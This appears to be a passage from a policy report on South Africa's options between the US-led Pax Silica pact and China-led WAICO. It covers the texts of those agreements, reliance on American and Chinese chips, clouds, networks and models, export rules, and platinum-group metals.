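Members also get access to shared investment opportunities, though it is unclear how much money is behind them. The State Department said in March that it intended to work with Congress to put $250 million into a fund for extracting and processing critical minerals, TechCentral reported. Helberg has spoken as if the fund already exists. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, he described working with colleagues to establish a Pax Silica fund and praised it as a way to "leverage public dollars". Yet Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still called the $250 million "proposed" on 3 December, and questioned how Washington would finance both the fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.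 Even the full $250 million would be a modest sum in mining, where a single big platinum mine can cost more than that to build.

TechCentral warned that countries outside the pact risk losing the capital, chip allocations and processing deals that follow from it. That could happen, particularly if American officials start to favour members when allocating chips. So far, though, South Africa seems to have missed out only on a promise to try and a fund whose status is uncertain.

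Joining the pact can also be unpopular at home. Its plans include a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields in the Philippines, a member country. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the alliance over the hub. Mining companies in South Africa have often been in disputes with nearby communities, and a foreign-backed minerals project there could well meet similar resistance.

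Counts of Pax Silica's members differ. TechCentral counted 24 signatories in August, including the EU, and said Taiwan was taking part without signing. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean views the initiative favourably but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, two of America's closest economic partners.

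In August, none of the signatories was African. The list may have grown since then. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said in Washington in September that his country planned to sign, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). It is unclear whether Lithuania has signed, or whether any African government joined during the autumn. None of the ten members that signed the further declaration in San Francisco in November was African.

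### The AI Opportunity Statement and the export programme

At the June summit, Washington also offered a second, even looser text to a wider group. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 35 countries and regions that signed it, including Japan but not South Africa.

The AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is mainly about how governments should treat the AI industry. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They also intend to work together on data centres and access to computing power. These are shared aims and aren't binding, and the benefits are vague too. Reuters wrote that signatories have "symbolically agreed" with Washington on a common purpose.

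A South African government could accept most of the statement. The part on regulation might cause difficulty, because Malatsi's department is still rewriting the national AI policy, and if South Africa signed, American companies could quote the statement against any rule they disliked. But the statement welcomes both open and closed-source models, so it doesn't rule out the open-weight models that China promotes.

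The signatories pledge to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. Japan or South Korea could supply parts of that stack, but South Africa makes neither advanced chips nor the most capable models, so it would more likely be a customer.

The United States already had a programme for selling complete packages of this kind. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, by executive order, to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular country or region. Each package has to cover chips, data-centre and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, such as those for health care or farming. The companies say who would build, own and run the data centres, and what help they want from the federal government. If officials choose a package as a priority, federal agencies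 can support it with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance.

The order does not make Pax Silica membership a condition for buyers, so a South African province could in principle buy one of these packages. But officials choose which proposals to support, and they may prefer buyers from what the AI Action Plan called "America's AI alliance". The order also aims to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Officials might therefore see a proposal for a country that buys from both sides as a chance to displace Huawei, or as a security risk.

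A complete package is convenient for the buyer, and cheap American finance would make it more so, but it would also lock the buyer in at every layer. A hospital that buys Nvidia chips, an American cloud service and a Chinese open-weight model separately can replace one of them later, which would be much harder if it had bought every layer from one consortium on a ten-year loan. A government that wanted to keep both American and Chinese suppliers could still accept such a package, but it would need to negotiate the right to replace individual parts.

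### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States asks for more in the third text, a declaration that ten governments signed on 15 November 2026 at a "Founders Retreat" Helberg convened for Pax Silica in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists India and the first nine signatories of Pax Silica, including the United States.

The declaration identifies two kinds of assets that members should protect. The first is sensitive technology, which covers anything whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage. This includes software, materials, components and know-how as well as finished goods. The second is critical infrastructure, which covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Members worry about hostile control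 of these systems and about who can see the data passing through them.

The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules on both kinds of assets. They propose five working groups, on policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. The State Department described the result as "a working partnership" whose members share the same minimum standards and have a way to put them into practice. The department mentions no penalties, and the benefits are still mostly the ones Pax Silica already offered, such as access to technology and protection for private investment. But a government in a working group on supply-chain security has to answer the other members' questions, which can put more pressure on it than a statement of shared beliefs.

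South Africa would find this text much harder to sign than the December one. In it, the members call themselves "aligned partners", but South Africa's foreign ministry has called the country non-aligned for decades. The concern about hostile control of communications would also raise the issue of Huawei's equipment almost immediately.

More governments may have signed since. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the following week. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily on 25 November, still referred to the United States and nine others, as did Bureaucracy Times in December. The Europeans may therefore not have joined on schedule, although both articles were describing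 the original ceremony. Science and Technology Daily called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

### The draft letter

Nothing in the published terms of the three texts forbids a member from joining a Chinese organisation. State Department officials evidently saw this as a problem. In mid-August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, described an internal draft of a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

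The draft calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" and more than a "membership subscription". It says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that a member cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft does not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that it was difficult to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI".

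TechCentral quoted the line about being part of everything as if it came from the American declaration, but it comes from the letter. This matters to South Africa because the roughly 24 governments that signed the declaration did not agree to any such condition. Some officials in Washington wanted to add one afterwards. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) makes a similar point, that the pact is non-binding and the letter was an attempt to make up for that.

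The draft's wording also leaves room for argument. A country would have to leave WAICO only if WAICO duplicated Pax Silica and its "expectations" conflicted with American ones. Kazakhstan or South Africa could reply that WAICO mostly offers training and standards, and that its members remain free to work with others. Some of the 35 addressees had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, and could argue that the quoted condition concerns Pax Silica. Given the official's remarks, both arguments would probably help little in practice.

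It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, still described it as unsent on 17 August. A month after the leak, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* wrote that Washington was "signaling" that a country might not be able to sit on both sides. That wording suggests Washington had not yet delivered an ultimatum, but the State Department could have sent a version later or passed on the message privately.

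South Africa would not have received the letter, because it had not signed the AI Opportunity Statement, but the draft is still the best available guide to what an American invitation might involve. Malatsi promised to consider any such request on its merits, which would be quite different if Washington expected South Africa to leave WAICO first.

On 19 August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded that Beijing "firmly opposes taking sides and camp-based confrontation" on AI, and that all countries have the right to choose their partners according to their own conditions and needs, TechCentral reported. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an earlier and blunter article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two.

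Lin's answer is close to South Africa's own position. Beijing gives up very little by defending dual membership, because China gains when a country that already works with Washington also joins WAICO. But the right to choose a partner is worth less if that partner stops supplying AI, and Reuters noted in the same August report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models.

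### Kazakhstan in both camps

In June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. American officials celebrated because it has large reserves of critical minerals. A month later, Kazakhstan helped found WAICO. If Washington meant to enforce the rule in the draft letter, Kazakhstan was the obvious place to start.

Kazakhstan's government said nothing in public about the letter and kept working with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research on 18 August, a few days after the leak. The two countries were also developing models to manage water supplies, and engineers from Kazakhstan's national space company had recently trained in China. A commentator quoted in The Times of Central Asia defended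 the Chinese option, arguing that the Americans were moving away from open source and that sharing technology with them would become harder.

RFE/RL still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groups on 13 September. No expulsion or other penalty was publicly known by then, and what has happened since is uncertain. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica, including all the others that joined in June. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it was punished for belonging to WAICO.

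Washington has a practical reason not to expel Kazakhstan from the pact. It wanted the country in for its minerals, and expulsion would make them easier for China to get. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* relays a report that makes this argument and judges the pact's enforcement to be weak. According to the report, Washington's real leverage is in chips, because AI processors need replacing every few years and a country that relies on American ones must keep buying them.

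G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that in February 2026 G42 announced a system for showing that it met Pax Silica's compliance demands. The Pax Silica declaration contains no such demands. G42 wanted American technology badly enough to meet expectations that went beyond the published text, and a South African data-centre company might do the same long before its government signed anything.

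Uzbekistan is closer to South Africa's position, since it joined WAICO and stayed out of Pax Silica. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the Uzbek president, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China's open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said.

Larger countries have made different choices. India aligned itself further with the United States by signing in San Francisco, as Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported. It did not join WAICO, so its BRICS membership does not seem to break the rule in the draft letter. Indonesia, also a BRICS member, helped found WAICO and was not in Pax Silica as of September. Brazil made the same choice as Indonesia and is one of the five countries named in Washington's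 November chip rule, although WAICO may not have been the reason.

Kazakhstan's experience is therefore only partly reassuring for South Africa. Kazakhstan was already in Pax Silica when it joined WAICO, and removing it would have meant a public quarrel with a country whose accession American officials had just praised. South Africa would be seeking entry after signing up to WAICO, and the United States could keep it out simply by not inviting it.

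## How much does South Africa already rely on each country?

South Africa joined the Chinese-led AI organisation and stayed out of the American pact, but most of the AI technology it uses is American. No official figures seem to divide its AI spending by supplier, so any breakdown has to rely on company announcements, surveys and usage estimates, many of them from firms with a commercial interest. American companies clearly lead in chips, cloud services and chatbots. Huawei is strongest in the networks that connect users to them. Chinese models are cheap and easy to obtain, but it is hard to tell how many South Africans use them.

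### Chips

In October 2025 the South African technology group Altron announced what it called the country's first operational "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre that specialises in training and running AI. Altron rents out Nvidia processors and software to customers such as Lelapa AI, which develops models for African languages. The Taiwanese company ASUS supplied the hardware, and the American firm HPE supplied the software for the marketplace where customers buy AI services. The equipment sits in one of Teraco's new Johannesburg data centres, according to TechCentral's *Why Altron is building an AI factory in Johannesburg* (2025).

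Cassava Technologies, which grew out of a telecoms business and operates across Africa, has larger plans. Its founder, Strive Masiyiwa, said in November 2025 that it had bought 12,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI). About 3,000 of them would go to Cape Town, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Six months later Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava's South African business, told the technology news site ITWeb that the Cape Town centre would go live soon and that the company hoped to add a 20-megawatt site in Johannesburg. Suleman called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent an "aspiration", so Cassava may not have received all the chips Masiyiwa mentioned. Even the full Cape Town allotment would be small by world standards, since about 200 times as many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

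African businesses will still use a good deal of global technology under Cassava's project, though the company's operations chief, Ahmed El Beheiry, said in Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* that it would make them more than consumers of that technology. Google and Nvidia both own shares in Cassava. Gibson reported for the news site IT-Online that the company would also offer its customers Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, two American closed models (models whose developers keep the parameters private).

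In August 2026, four companies from South Africa, Dubai and Taiwan announced a third project, which will also use Nvidia chips. It will put more than 400 B300 processors into a South African data centre. The companies did not say when service will start, according to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). No South African company seems to have announced a comparable installation of Huawei's Ascend chips.

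The best-known survey, World Wide Worx's *The South African Generative AI Roadmap 2025* (2025), supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It reports that 99 per cent of respondents named Nvidia as a key hardware supplier for AI, while Huawei's standing fell sharply. Intel and Dell, which commissioned the survey, came next with 93 and 92 per cent. Only 3 per cent of respondents had an advanced deployment on their own premises, so most were probably naming brands they had heard of rather than bought.

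Money for chips can also come from countries other than the United States and China. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes a GPU cluster for African researchers, part of a £58 million programme that Britain and Canada fund together. The researchers therefore don't need American or Chinese funding for the cluster, though they probably still depend on American chip designers.

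### Cloud and electricity

Microsoft plans to spend R5.4 billion (about $300 million) on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier R20.4 billion. Amazon, Google and Oracle also have cloud regions there, which are groups of data centres that serve nearby customers. Huawei operates three data centres in the country. These figures come from *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026), an opinion article by a South African AI law researcher.

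These numbers can't show market share, because they count buildings rather than the customers who use them. The American companies do seem to be well ahead. African Business' *How AI is rewiring South Africa* (2026) lists the cloud infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Huawei's, among the factors behind the spread of AI in South African banks, shops, mines and government.

South Africa has more data centres than any other African country. According to Maetsa's *Sovereignty AI* (2026), President Ramaphosa has spoken of 55, with more than R50 billion of investment to come over three years. *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026), a JURIST commentary by the legal scholar Shirley Genga, cites 61. Most of these data centres handle ordinary computing, such as bank records and company email. Maetsa, who works on digital innovation at the energy company Sasol, argues that a country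 can host data centres without controlling them. The better test of control is who holds the encryption keys, who sets the prices and who can move the work elsewhere.

South Africa depends least on either country for electricity. It generates most of its power from its own coal, although many of the solar panels it has added in recent years came from China.

### Networks

Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G mobile networks and around 70 per cent of its 4G networks by 2021, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Huawei's share in South Africa could well be lower, since the country's mobile operators also buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Adams credits Huawei with a major role in South Africa's fibre network too.

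No American company sells complete mobile networks on the scale of these three, so an operator that removed Huawei's equipment would become more dependent on Europe. American companies matter more in undersea internet cables. Google and Meta have both paid for large ones that land in South Africa.

Thibaut argues that Chinese firms increasingly sell networks, cloud services and applications together, and that a customer who buys one layer has a reason to buy the next because the products work well together. The South African evidence for this is mixed at best. Huawei has supplied the country's mobile operators for many years, yet the new AI data centres run on Nvidia chips and most businesses use American chatbots. A phone connected to a Huawei mast opens ChatGPT just as easily as DeepSeek. Huawei's network business has so far brought it customers and contacts in the country, but not control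 of the layers above.

### Models

ChatGPT is far ahead among larger businesses. ITWeb reports that 93 per cent of businesses in the World Wide Worx survey used it, presumably meaning 93 per cent of those that used generative AI, since a third of respondents did not use any. Microsoft's Copilot rose from third place to second, according to Mzekandaba (2025), who puts the sample at just over 100 mid-sized and large companies. Another third of respondents relied entirely on tools their employers had not approved, so managers may not know which models their staff use.

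The main estimates for the population as a whole come from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the share of working-age South Africans using generative AI at 21.1 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TechCentral reported that the share had reached 23.1 per cent by the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from its own products, then scales it up to account for phones and for people whose devices it cannot see (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). Most South Africans go online by phone, so these estimates depend heavily on that scaling.

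These percentages do not show whose AI people were using, but Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions. Microsoft gives several reasons, including that DeepSeek's chatbot is free and that Huawei promotes it. Euronews (2026) adds that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and that it did well in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. South Africa may not follow the same pattern, because it is richer than any of those countries and its companies already pay for a lot of American software.

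The web analytics firm StatCounter produced a very different result. In February 2026 it gave ChatGPT 79.2 per cent of chatbot use in Africa and DeepSeek 0.01 per cent, according to the data site Voronoi. StatCounter counts visits to websites that come from links in a chatbot's answers, so it misses people who read the answer without clicking a link. Neither StatCounter nor Microsoft would count a bank's use of an open-weight model on its own servers. American chatbots probably lead in South Africa, but these figures cannot measure the size of that lead, and companies could be making considerable use of Chinese models internally.

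### Huawei's DeepSeek bundle

Huawei has been trying to increase that use. In May 2025 it held a workshop in Johannesburg to promote DeepSeek's models on its cloud, with tools that let customers search their own documents, create video avatars or query a database in plain language. Huawei reported significant interest from South African organisations, but its three success stories were all about Chinese companies, according to its own account of the event, ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025).

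Later that year, Harrison Li, a Huawei Cloud executive, presented a similar offer to developers and business leaders in Nairobi, according to Africa Briefing, which cites a Bloomberg report. Adams, citing the same report, says the bundle was in some cases more than 90 per cent cheaper, though it is unclear which rival product it was compared with.

A discount of that size is plausible. In August 2026, *Africa's AI future dangles on a US-China tightrope* (Pillai, 2026) compared prices per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25, and Chinese open-weight models cost as little as $1.71, about 85 per cent less. Pillai, who runs a technology company, compared an expensive American model with the cheapest Chinese ones, so the typical gap will be smaller.

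### One department, three ways to buy

Suppose the Department of Social Development wants summaries of appeals from people who have lost a disability grant. The files contain names, identity numbers and medical details. The department downloads an open-weight DeepSeek model and runs it on rented Nvidia chips in Johannesburg. Altron's service would suit this because it offers open-source and proprietary models on hardware in South Africa. The replacement times in the table are rough guesses.

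| Layer | Supplier | What it would take to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | South Africa's grid | Generators can cover an outage, but not for long |
| Building | Teraco, whose majority owner is American | Some months, to move the servers |
| Servers and chips | ASUS and Nvidia | New hardware, and new code if the chips are not Nvidia's |
| Platform software | Nvidia and HPE | Weeks or months, depending on how much the department uses |
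| Model | DeepSeek | Days to download another, then some weeks of testing |
| Application | A South African contractor | Depends on who owns the code |

The appeals stay in Johannesburg. South Africa's data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), governs how the department handles them. But Genga points out that POPIA does not cover the whole life of an AI system or every risk it poses.

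DeepSeek receives nothing. A downloaded model is a file of numbers and cannot send the appeals to China by itself. The software that runs the model could send them, so the department's engineers would want to block any internet connection that software does not need. The model might still reflect its Chinese training, for instance by avoiding topics that Beijing considers sensitive. That would hardly matter for a disability grant, but it might matter at the foreign ministry.

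American law could in theory reach the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a provider within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are. Altron is South African, so American investigators would normally have to go through the South African authorities. Teraco, which operates the building, is mostly owned by an American company, but that company has no control over a tenant's files. The risk would grow if HPE or Nvidia engineers could log in remotely to fix faults, so the department should find out whether they can. Encryption helps protect stored files, but a model normally has to process text unencrypted, and whoever runs the servers could in principle read it too.

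The department could buy the same summaries from an American company such as OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud, or rent DeepSeek from Huawei.

| | Own copy of DeepSeek on rented Nvidia chips | American closed model | DeepSeek on Huawei's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the appeals go | Johannesburg | Johannesburg or abroad, depending on the contract | Johannesburg, if the contract guarantees it |
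| Foreign government with the most direct legal reach | The United States, but only weakly | The United States | China |
| Can the department keep the model if it leaves? | Yes | No | Yes, by downloading it again |
| Hardest part to replace | The chips | The model and the tools around it | Huawei's tools |

An American closed model would probably give better summaries with less work for the department. Adams expects more reliable data protection from American suppliers than from Huawei. But Microsoft is an American company, so the CLOUD Act applies to it even when the data never leave Johannesburg. If the supplier withdrew the model, the department could not run a copy elsewhere.

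Huawei's cloud could also keep the appeals in South Africa, and POPIA would still apply. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei has long said it would refuse to hand over customers' data, but it could hardly defy Beijing for long. Microsoft, by contrast, can challenge an order in an independent court. The department could easily move the DeepSeek model to another provider, since its parameters are the same everywhere. Huawei's document-search tools would probably be harder to replace, because the department's staff would have spent months setting them up.

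Employees might also paste appeals into DeepSeek's free app without permission. The app sends what they type to servers in China. This is far riskier than running a downloaded copy of the model, though people tend to describe both as "using DeepSeek".

Running a private copy of a model is the safest arrangement for the data, but not the cheapest. If the department summarised 10,000 appeals a month at 2,000 tokens each, it would pay about $225 a month for GPT-5.5 at Pillai's prices and about $34 for the cheapest Chinese models. A national department could afford either. Renting enough Nvidia chips to run a large DeepSeek model around the clock could easily cost more than $100,000 a year. The department could reduce that cost by running a smaller model on a single chip or sharing the hardware with other departments, but a private copy makes financial sense only with heavy use.

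### How far the layers mix

Many American companies already use both Chinese and American models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in a March 2026 study by Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one engineer may download the same model many times. One person Fortune quoted thought a company might well use a Chinese model for one task and Claude for another.

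Spending data suggest a smaller shift. Ramp, an American company that tracks business spending, found that 6.1 per cent of its customers who paid for AI in July 2026 were paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those customers will have chosen American open models.

The US government would therefore find it awkward to object when a South African department runs a Chinese model, as firms in California do. The chip rule of November 2026 doesn't seem to forbid this either, since the department is not a company headquartered in China.

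Adams is more worried about mixing, and argues that without minimum terms from the government, it gives a country the worst of each option, with its data open to foreign governments and prices it cannot influence. That is too pessimistic about the grant appeals, because the department could keep its data in Johannesburg and change models without a minister's approval. The argument fits cloud contracts better, because a single department has little power to bargain with Microsoft or Huawei, and the government as a whole would have much more.

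Pillai thinks the chance to mix American and Chinese technology is quickly disappearing as software for the two countries' chips diverges. But most Chinese open-weight models still run on Nvidia's chips. If their developers stopped supporting Nvidia, South African users would notice only when they wanted a newer version.

Running an American model on Chinese chips is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers download their best models, so a South African company could not run them on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could adapt an American open-weight model to run on Ascend, but it would have to ignore the US government's warning against using those chips. So mixing usually means running a Chinese model on American hardware. The grant department could replace DeepSeek with an American open-weight model within weeks, but when its chips wore out, it would probably have to buy from Nvidia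 again.

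## What could either power withhold, and what can South Africa offer?

The grant department can probably replace its Nvidia chips when they wear out without permission from Washington, because as of early December 2026, American export rules do not seem to require a licence for an ordinary sale of advanced chips to a South African customer. But the US Commerce Department could change that quickly, and both Washington and Beijing could limit access to their AI models. South Africa can offer a fairly small market and metals, which matter much more to carmakers than to the companies that build AI hardware.

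### Buying American chips

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. About 18 close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy none. About 120 others, including South Africa, could buy only up to a cap, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Each capped country could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

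The cap was about four times what Cassava says it has bought for the whole continent. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards it, and Microsoft and Amazon could apply for exemptions. The cap would probably not have stopped any project South African companies have announced.

The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to the American law firm Pillsbury, after Congress's auditors faulted how the Commerce Department had suspended it. Officials had meanwhile drafted another rule. Under a version described by Fudan University, projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed prior American approval. The government withdrew the draft, and an official said it "was always a draft", according to Tech Jack Solutions.

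The tier system formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the rule now in force. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also requires licences for three existing groups of countries that Washington considers risky, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's official country list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, does not place South Africa in any of those groups.

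Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department filed the rule that put Singapore on the licence list. South Africa has signed neither text and faces no such licence requirement, so staying outside has not yet put it at a disadvantage on chips.

A South African buyer can still run into the rules through its Chinese connections.

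| Transaction in South Africa | Does it need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Altron buys Nvidia chips to rent to local companies | Apparently not |
| A Chinese company buys advanced Nvidia chips for a Johannesburg data centre | Yes |
| Cassava rents a few dozen processors to a Chinese company | Apparently not |
| Cassava rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |

The second row follows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirms that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these items wherever it operates. Huawei would therefore struggle to offer the latest Nvidia processors on its South African cloud. It could offer its own Ascend chips, but Washington warns customers against using them.

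The last two rows depend on a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s at the Reuters conversion rate. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it, and the 400 or so B300s in the project that four companies announced in August might exceed it if Chinese customers rented them all. Morrison Foerster notes that an operator has to add up the capacity of data centres that it runs as a single system, and that the rule also covers customers who come after the chips have been delivered. Before this rule, the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A South African company with Nvidia chips can still serve both sides, but only up to a limit that Washington sets.

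The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The stated reason for adding a country is the risk that chips will be diverted to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and a lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. If South Africa were added to the list, Altron and Cassava would need licences, but American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could keep adding chips to their South African data centres without them, provided the exporters filed reports. South Africans would probably rent more of their computing from American cloud companies.

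### Access to the strongest models

Washington has already cut off foreign access to American AI models once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, without detailing the security concern, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*. Anthropic shut both models down. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

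The order covered Japanese and British users as well as South African ones, so joining Pax Silica would not have helped South Africa. It is unclear when the government lifted the order or on what terms, though Anthropic released successors to both models in November.

In July the Trump administration began dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users of their cybersecurity models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, so the extent of the administration's control is disputed.

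A South African bank could lose a lot from such a system. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the bank's security staff and thieves. If Washington left the bank off the early list, its staff would have weaker tools, while thieves might have found a way to use the better ones. The grant department would lose little, because summarising letters doesn't require the strongest model.

Existing export law gives foreign customers little assurance that they will keep their access. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that a foreigner who used software on an American server, without downloading it, had not received an export. The June order stopped such users anyway. The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's export category for the parameters of advanced closed models, but the government may not need that category to issue another order like June's.

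Beijing is moving in a similar direction, according to *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026), but much less is known about its plans. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in August mentioned them in one sentence, without identifying the models or explaining how the limits would work. China could block foreign accounts on its companies' online services, or tell developers to stop publishing the parameters of their best models. The second would be worse for South Africa, because it would end the supply of new models that a department can run on its own hardware.

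Beijing also has a reason not to restrict access to its models. Xi Jinping used the launch of WAICO to promote Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American technology, and the other members would have cause to complain if China stopped supplying them. China could exempt members from any restrictions. That would finally give WAICO membership a clear practical value, but it would also make the organisation look much more like a bloc.

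### What would still work after a cut-off

Much depends on whether South Africans hold the technology themselves or use it over a connection that somebody else controls.

| What the supplier withdraws | What stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | The whole service, at once | The customer's own documents and tests |
| An open-weight model | New versions | Every copy already downloaded |
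| Nvidia chips | New orders, and perhaps repairs and software updates | Installed chips, until they fail |
| An American cloud service in Johannesburg | Everything the provider runs | Backups held elsewhere |
| Huawei's network equipment | Spare parts and updates | The masts, probably for years |

Downloaded models are the cheapest protection. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can delete them remotely, and a large one takes up roughly a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The South African government could keep copies of all the leading open models for very little money. However, the copies would quickly fall behind newer models, and one downloaded in 2026 could not reliably answer questions about a law passed in 2028 unless somebody supplied the text or trained it further.

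The copy is also useless without hardware. Technology Magazine's *Why Nvidia is Targeting Data Centre Expansion Across Africa* reported that Cassava's 3,000 Nvidia processors were already in place. If so, they could run open-weight models for government departments for several years after an embargo, because chips usually last about five years in heavy use and engineers can take parts from broken servers to keep others going. South Africa would have time to look for another supplier, but the only obvious one for large orders would be Chinese.

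### Where the metals go

South Africa mines roughly 70 per cent of the world's platinum and about 38 per cent of its manganese, according to US Geological Survey figures quoted by TechCentral. Adams's higher figure of about 88 per cent is the country's share of known reserves of all the platinum-group metals, meaning ore that companies could profitably mine. Reserves matter over decades, but mine output is the better guide for a negotiation about chips in 2027 because it shows how much buyers would lose if South Africa stopped selling next month.

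Neither figure shows how much of the metal ends up in AI hardware. Statistics on metal use don't separate AI from other electronics, so the shares below are approximate and cover electronics as a whole.

| Metal | Main use | Use in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | Car catalysts, about two-fifths of demand | Hard disks, a few per cent of demand at most |
| Palladium | Car catalysts, about four-fifths | Connectors and some small components |
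| Rhodium | Car catalysts, more than four-fifths | Equipment that makes glass fibre for circuit boards |
| Ruthenium | Electronics and chemicals | Hard disks and resistors |
| Manganese | Steel, about nine-tenths | Very little |

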